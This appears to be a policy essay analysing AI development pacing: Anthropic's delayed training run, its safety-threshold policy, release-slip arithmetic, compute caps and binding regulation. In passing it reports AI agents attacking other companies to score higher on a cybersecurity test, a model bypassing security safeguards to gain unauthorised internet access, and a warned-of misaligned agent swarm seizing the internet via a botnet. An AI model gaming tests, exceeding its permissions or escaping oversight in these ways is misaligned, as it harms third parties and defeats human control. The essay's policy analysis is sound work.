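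A pause in general releases keeps new models away from most customers, but employees can still use them to develop the next generation, and the pause may even free up computing power for research. Delaying the start of training affects research automation more directly because it postpones a model that could speed up research further. Even so, existing models can continue to design experiments and write code during those six weeks.

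In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents Anthropic's actions as first steps towards laws that would bind the whole industry. His outline includes risk assessments, testing, audits, "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and outside evaluators who work inside companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic had already begun working with such evaluators. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable", but he is convinced companies need to slow down.

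Nine months after Anthropic gave up its general commitment to delay, it chose to delay anyway. As with Mythos Preview, the delay was voluntary, so competitors and regulators cannot rely on it as they could on a binding rule.

The formal consequences will mostly appear in the next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027. It should cover the security projects, the logging of AI development and Anthropic's alignment assessments.

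When Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, more than three weeks after the determination, it still listed version 3.4 from July as current. That version has no higher threshold for automated research, so if AI tripled or quadrupled the pace of progress, Anthropic would have to describe this in its Risk Reports, but no further trigger would apply.

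## What does the episode predict about the pace of development?

Claude Opus 4 launched without a visible delay, probably because Anthropic had started on the safeguards early enough. Whether a future trigger delays a release depends on the same comparison of lead time with warning time:

release slip = max(0, lead time − warning time)

The examples below use the ASL-3 dates to illustrate how this works, but they do not reconstruct what happened, since the real preparation took at least a year.

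If all the preparation had taken 87 days, the longest possible gap between Anthropic's decision to protect its next top model and the launch of Opus 4, starting it 87 days before the model was ready would not have delayed the release.

Suppose AI capabilities advance twice as fast, but the early signs of danger still appear at the same level of ability. The dangerous model then follows those signs after about 44 days instead of 87. If the safeguards still take 87 days, the release is delayed by about 43 days. If AI also halves the time needed for the safeguard work, there is again no delay.

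Given the same warning, longer projects can delay a launch more. Anthropic published its plans 219 days before it activated ASL-3. If it had needed all 219 days and had started only when the warning came, 87 days before launch, Opus 4 would have launched 132 days late.

| Illustration | Lead time (days) | Warning time (days) | Release slip (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87-day job, ordinary pace | 87 | 87 | 0 |
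| 87-day job, capabilities twice as fast | 87 | 44 | 43 |
| 87-day job, capabilities and safeguard work twice as fast | 44 | 44 | 0 |
| 219-day job, ordinary pace | 219 | 87 | 132 |
| 219-day job, capabilities twice as fast | 219 | 44 | 175 |
| 219-day job, capabilities and safeguard work twice as fast | 110 | 44 | 66 |

If model development and safeguard preparation both ran twice as fast, the delay from the longer, 219-day preparation would fall from 132 days to 66. But models would improve as much in those 66 days as they do in 132 days at the old pace, so a competitor that did not wait would gain just as much on Anthropic. To avoid any delay at the doubled pace of development, Anthropic would have to finish the 219-day preparation in 44 days, about five times as fast.

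A doubling of the pace is a realistic assumption, since METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was already improving its models about twice as fast as before. Faster progress shortens the warning time because companies often set warnings by gains in ability rather than by days. For example, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy called for full testing after a fourfold gain in effective compute. At the 35-fold yearly growth Anthropic estimated for 2018 to 2024, a fourfold gain takes about 142 days. If progress is twice as fast, it takes 71 days, and Anthropic aimed to spend about a month of that time on the testing itself.

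In September, Amodei (2026) worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6–12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If safeguards against this took as long as ASL-3 did, and Anthropic began them that month, they could be up to 14 months late. They would be on time only if the work took 12 months and the agents took 12 months to become that capable. The comparison is rough because preventing misaligned behaviour is a different problem from blocking questions about pathogens.

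### Which safeguard work can AI speed up?

The delay on the 87-day job disappears only if AI speeds up safeguard work as much as it speeds up model development. That is plausible for work that consists mostly of writing and testing software. Language models already generate the classifiers' training data and find jailbreaks faster than the people in Anthropic's bug bounties. They can also write code for security controls and search logs for suspicious behaviour.

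Other tasks have to wait for people or for outside events:

- **Laboratory trials** need volunteers, and cells grow at their own speed.
- **Limits on outbound data** can tighten only after staff have watched ordinary traffic for a while.
- **Cloud partners** have to install the same classifiers, and they have schedules of their own.
- **Outside assessments** take time even with good access. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026.

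Even a modest amount of such work is enough to delay the release. Suppose 30 of the 87 days are spent on tasks that nobody can shorten. If AI halves the other 57, preparation still takes about 59 days, and with 44 days of warning the release is about 15 days late. If a release had to wait for an outside assessment that took as long as METR's, the assessment alone would delay it by about a month.

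AI also can't safely do all the checking. A company that suspects its models are misaligned needs someone other than those models to verify their safety work, and this becomes a bigger problem as the models do more of it.

A company can also reassign staff from building models to working on safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in the months before December, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. More people on safeguards should shorten the lead time, and fewer people on the models should lengthen the warning time. The gain is hard to predict because new team members take time to become useful.

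### Delaying a release is different from slowing research

The formula gives the date customers get a model. The pace of AI development depends much more on research inside the company, which a late release does not necessarily slow.

ASL-3 mainly restricted public release, whereas research automation speeds up development through internal use. For instance, Anthropic's staff had a Mythos-class model three and a half months before the public did.

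*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of how a company might divide its computing power, with 64% going to research on more capable models and 19% to serving customers. Delaying a release would not reduce the research share, and might increase it.

Lost sales could eventually slow research by leaving less money for chips, but over a few weeks the effect on Anthropic would be small. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and its money on hand at $131 billion, before a stock market debut that raised $81 billion more. At that rate, six weeks of revenue would be about $7.7 billion, and a late model would cost the company only part of that.

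The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a slowdown, has estimated how much time various restrictions would gain. Larsen and Dean's estimate comes from this group, as do the other figures in the table below, which are from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

| Restriction | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay of one training run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
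| A 14-day wait before each new model may help with capabilities research | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| The same wait, but 60–90 days | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |
| A 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research from January 2027 | The "intelligence explosion", a period of rapid AI self-improvement, arrives about a year later |

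These are medians or rough estimates from very uncertain models, and Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. But the differences are large enough to be informative. Other research continues while one training run is delayed, and the run may later benefit from what the company learned in the meantime. A waiting period, however, affects the research itself, and the effect builds up because each new generation of models starts helping later.

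Anthropic is trying out the 14-day wait voluntarily. It will apply to each model that "advances the frontier", according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). If it had applied to Mythos Preview, staff could still have used the model for capabilities research for about 13 weeks before the public release, compared with about two weeks under a 90-day wait. Lifland's estimate for the 60–90-day wait assumes that it covers every incremental improvement, so the effect would be smaller if a company treated most updates as too minor to count.

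A cap on computing power could slow research more because experiments need so much of it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this using time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In the model, computing power for experiments drives the discovery of better algorithms, and if computing power grows half as fast, so do time horizons. However, the model rules out AI continuing to accelerate research through better software without more computing power. Research automation makes that more likely, so a cap might slow progress less than the model implies.

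The acceleration threshold that Anthropic declared met in November 2026 imposes none of these restrictions. It does not require any launch to wait for a new safeguard, so by design it does not delay releases.

### The incentive not to declare a threshold

A trigger has no effect until someone decides that a model has reached it, and that decision is harder to make when the expected delay is longer. Declaring that Opus 4 might need ASL-3 was easy because the protections were nearly ready and would add roughly 5% to the cost of running the model.

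Declaring that a model had reached CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 could have been ruinous. Karnofsky thought that security against states could require a pause of years, and he wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching those levels within two years. If the security work took four years and Anthropic had two years' warning, the delay would be two years. If capabilities advanced twice as fast, the warning would shrink to one year and the delay would grow to three.

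Karnofsky described enormous pressure to conclude that models were below these thresholds, or that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He had felt this pressure himself, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. The account helped his case for changing the policy, but it is still credible because it is an uncomfortable thing for an employee to admit about the company's risk assessments.

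The old policy's exception for competitors would not have solved the problem. GovAI points out that a company wanting to use such an exception would have an incentive to argue that its model added little to the overall risk, even if it added a lot.

Anthropic may have made the higher requirements sound slightly harder than they were. It illustrated the difficulty by citing RAND's judgement that the top level of RAND's security scale is "currently not possible", but GovAI equate the old ASL-4 security standard with level 4, one level lower. This weakens Anthropic's illustration more than its argument, because Anthropic had warned that AI R&D-5 might need more than ASL-4, and Karnofsky's doubts about the time available also apply to level 4.

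A company should be more willing to declare a threshold met if doing so no longer triggers burdensome requirements. The 2026 record only partly supports this. Anthropic declared the acceleration threshold met before it was sure that its existing models had crossed it. But in August, when a declaration would also have required little of the company, it reported a less than twofold speed-up, even though its central estimate was just below twofold. A company may also be reluctant to declare a threshold met because it worries about embarrassment, investors' reactions or regulation.

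Triggers that block deployment can also discourage testing. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) warns that companies would have less reason to release models or run them on tasks where they might behave badly, such as cyberattack evaluations. The public would then know less about what the best models can do.

One remedy is to make the consequences gradual, because a company near the limit has less reason to hide crossing it if the result is a 14-day wait rather than a pause of several years. Another is to let someone outside the company make the decision. METR's findings put Anthropic under some pressure in November, and evaluators with permanent access could do the same for every model. Neither remedy removes the incentive entirely, because somebody still has to define what counts as a significantly better model.

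### Are achievable targets enough?

Karnofsky's answer to this pressure was to set targets that are ambitious but achievable, as the ASL-3 protections against jailbreaks turned out to be.

The obvious objection is that a model's danger does not depend on what its developer can achieve. If a company sets only targets it can meet on time, the slip will always be close to zero. Its safeguards may improve a lot, but the trigger won't slow development, even when the remaining risk is high. The company also decides what is achievable, and it has an interest in choosing easy targets.

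Karnofsky could accept most of this, because he never saw a substantial voluntary pause as a core goal of these policies. He argues that an impossible target produces less safety than an achievable one, because people meet it only on paper or abandon it. That is a good reason for a company to set achievable goals for its safety teams, but it gives no reason to expect those goals to limit the pace of AI research. People who wanted the policy to limit that pace need another way to do it.

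### Would the old commitment have bought time?

Critics of the 2026 rewrite object that Anthropic gave up its commitment to delay before keeping it had ever required much sacrifice. They argue that the promise mattered most when it would be hard to keep, and that a promise withdrawn before then produces no delay.

GovAI's initial reaction was similar. They argued that the old commitment raised the reputational stakes, because a company that broke it would face public scrutiny and possibly regulation. A pause would also have credibly signalled that the danger was serious. A Risk Report in which a company admits to high risk and then justifies going ahead is unlikely to have the same effect. GovAI were also concerned that other developers might use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own policies, many of which they had modelled on the RSP.

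GovAI came to view the change more positively as it studied it. Anthropic's commitment to pause had always been conditional, although in 2023 the exception for competitors covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor close to causing a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened that exception in the second version of the policy. GovAI already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Karnofsky added that dropping the commitment at the last moment would have sent a worse message to other companies than openly explaining a revision.

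It is also not quite true that the commitment bought nothing, since it probably helped to get ASL-3 built early.

Later events make both positions harder to defend. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed a training run, which undermines the claim that it would never have accepted a delay. But it chose the date, length and conditions, and the delay is much shorter than a wait of years for protection against states. Nolan reports that Anthropic may extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

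The November decision was also hard to predict. In late October, Mowshowitz read Anthropic's S-1 and concluded that the company would not slow down on its own, apart from giving outside evaluators access. He also took the filing to mean that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement. Anthropic announced the delay about a month later. A competitor needs more notice than this to decide whether it can slow down without falling behind.

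Westover argues that it is hard to believe a company that promises to stop once the situation becomes dangerous, whereas a costly delay now shows that the company is serious. A surprise delay at the last minute also leaves governments little time to coordinate. Both points apply to the old policy as much as the new one.

### Does waiting alone hand the lead to others?

In defending the rewrite in February, Karnofsky argued that some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause by one developer as an opportunity rather than a warning. He also expected a company that paused without strong evidence to look alarmist, and thought its competitors might find it easier to raise money and hire people.

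By July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that a security breach had forced the company to pause training. In the breach, AI agents attacked other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Lotz, OpenAI again delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access.

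In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer to slow down together. An agreement that each side can verify solves this. Karnofsky rejected the comparison because he doubted that every competitor would want to slow down. The recent delays suggest that at least one major competitor, OpenAI, sometimes does, although it was reacting to incidents and has not promised to match Anthropic.

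How much of its lead a company loses depends on the length and kind of delay. If Anthropic's six-week delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, Anthropic loses very little of its lead, but the world also gains very little time before those capabilities arrive. The company can still use the six weeks to improve its security. If the delay slowed AI enough to make the world much safer, Anthropic would also lose a meaningful part of its lead. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, which is consistent with investors expecting little damage, but share prices move for many reasons.

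The objection is more serious for longer delays. Westover estimates that the United States is several months ahead of China, so a pause of several years could erase a lead many times that size. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese developers train models on the outputs of American ones and would have fewer advances to copy or steal. This is a good answer for a delay that covers all American companies, but it is weaker when one company waits alone, because Chinese developers could copy from its American competitors instead.

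Anthropic's lead may also help safety less than the company assumes. Amodei argues that a leading company has more influence in getting others to adopt better practices, but he acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as better safeguards. If he is right, losing some of the lead would have benefits as well as drawbacks.

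### Would binding rules slow the pace?

Many people on both sides of these arguments agree that one company cannot slow the industry for long. Later in 2026, after the policy rewrite, Anthropic argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and that governments had to do more. This partly answers GovAI's criticism that a company blaming a collective action problem for its weaker commitments should push harder for regulation.

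Amodei's latest proposals include a legal version of the if-then commitment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes his call for "blocking the training or deployment of models" that reach certain thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. Such a law would cover training as well as public release, and would remove the fear of being overtaken by other American companies.

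Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who gives a coordinated slowdown "zero chance" because xAI founder Elon Musk would never take part. That is a good argument against a voluntary agreement, but a law would not need Musk's consent. It would need enough political support to pass and someone to enforce it.

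Westover's criticism is harder to answer because it applies even if the law passes. He doubts that anyone currently knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Regulators would therefore have to rely on confusing and disputed judgements, under strong pressure to let companies continue. They might officially certify dangerous models as safe. He also concedes that such rules could delay development so long that an adversary overtakes the United States.

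As a stopgap, he would prefer limits that don't depend on judging each model, such as banning companies from using models less than six months old for AI research or capping the computing power they spend on that research. These limits are cruder because they would also delay safe models. But they are easier to check, and a company couldn't evade them by failing to declare that a model had reached a threshold. They are the better design if the aim is to slow research. Safety cases are still useful for deciding when to loosen the limits.

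Domestic rules would leave other countries free to continue development. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require slowing development for many years, much longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is more pessimistic about international restraint than about domestic regulation, but notes that advanced AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain. This dependence gives governments a way to enforce limits that they would lack if AI required only software.

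Voluntary delays can still be useful. Karnofsky has observed that lawmakers are much more willing to require what companies already do than what nobody has tried. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) warns that if nobody works out in advance how to slow AI development, policymakers will eventually choose a flawed method. Anthropic's 14-day trial is too short to slow research much, but it could show whether a company can keep a new model out of capabilities research while still using it for safety work, and how the company decides which models the delay covers. Designing a legal waiting period of 60 or 90 days would require answers to both questions.
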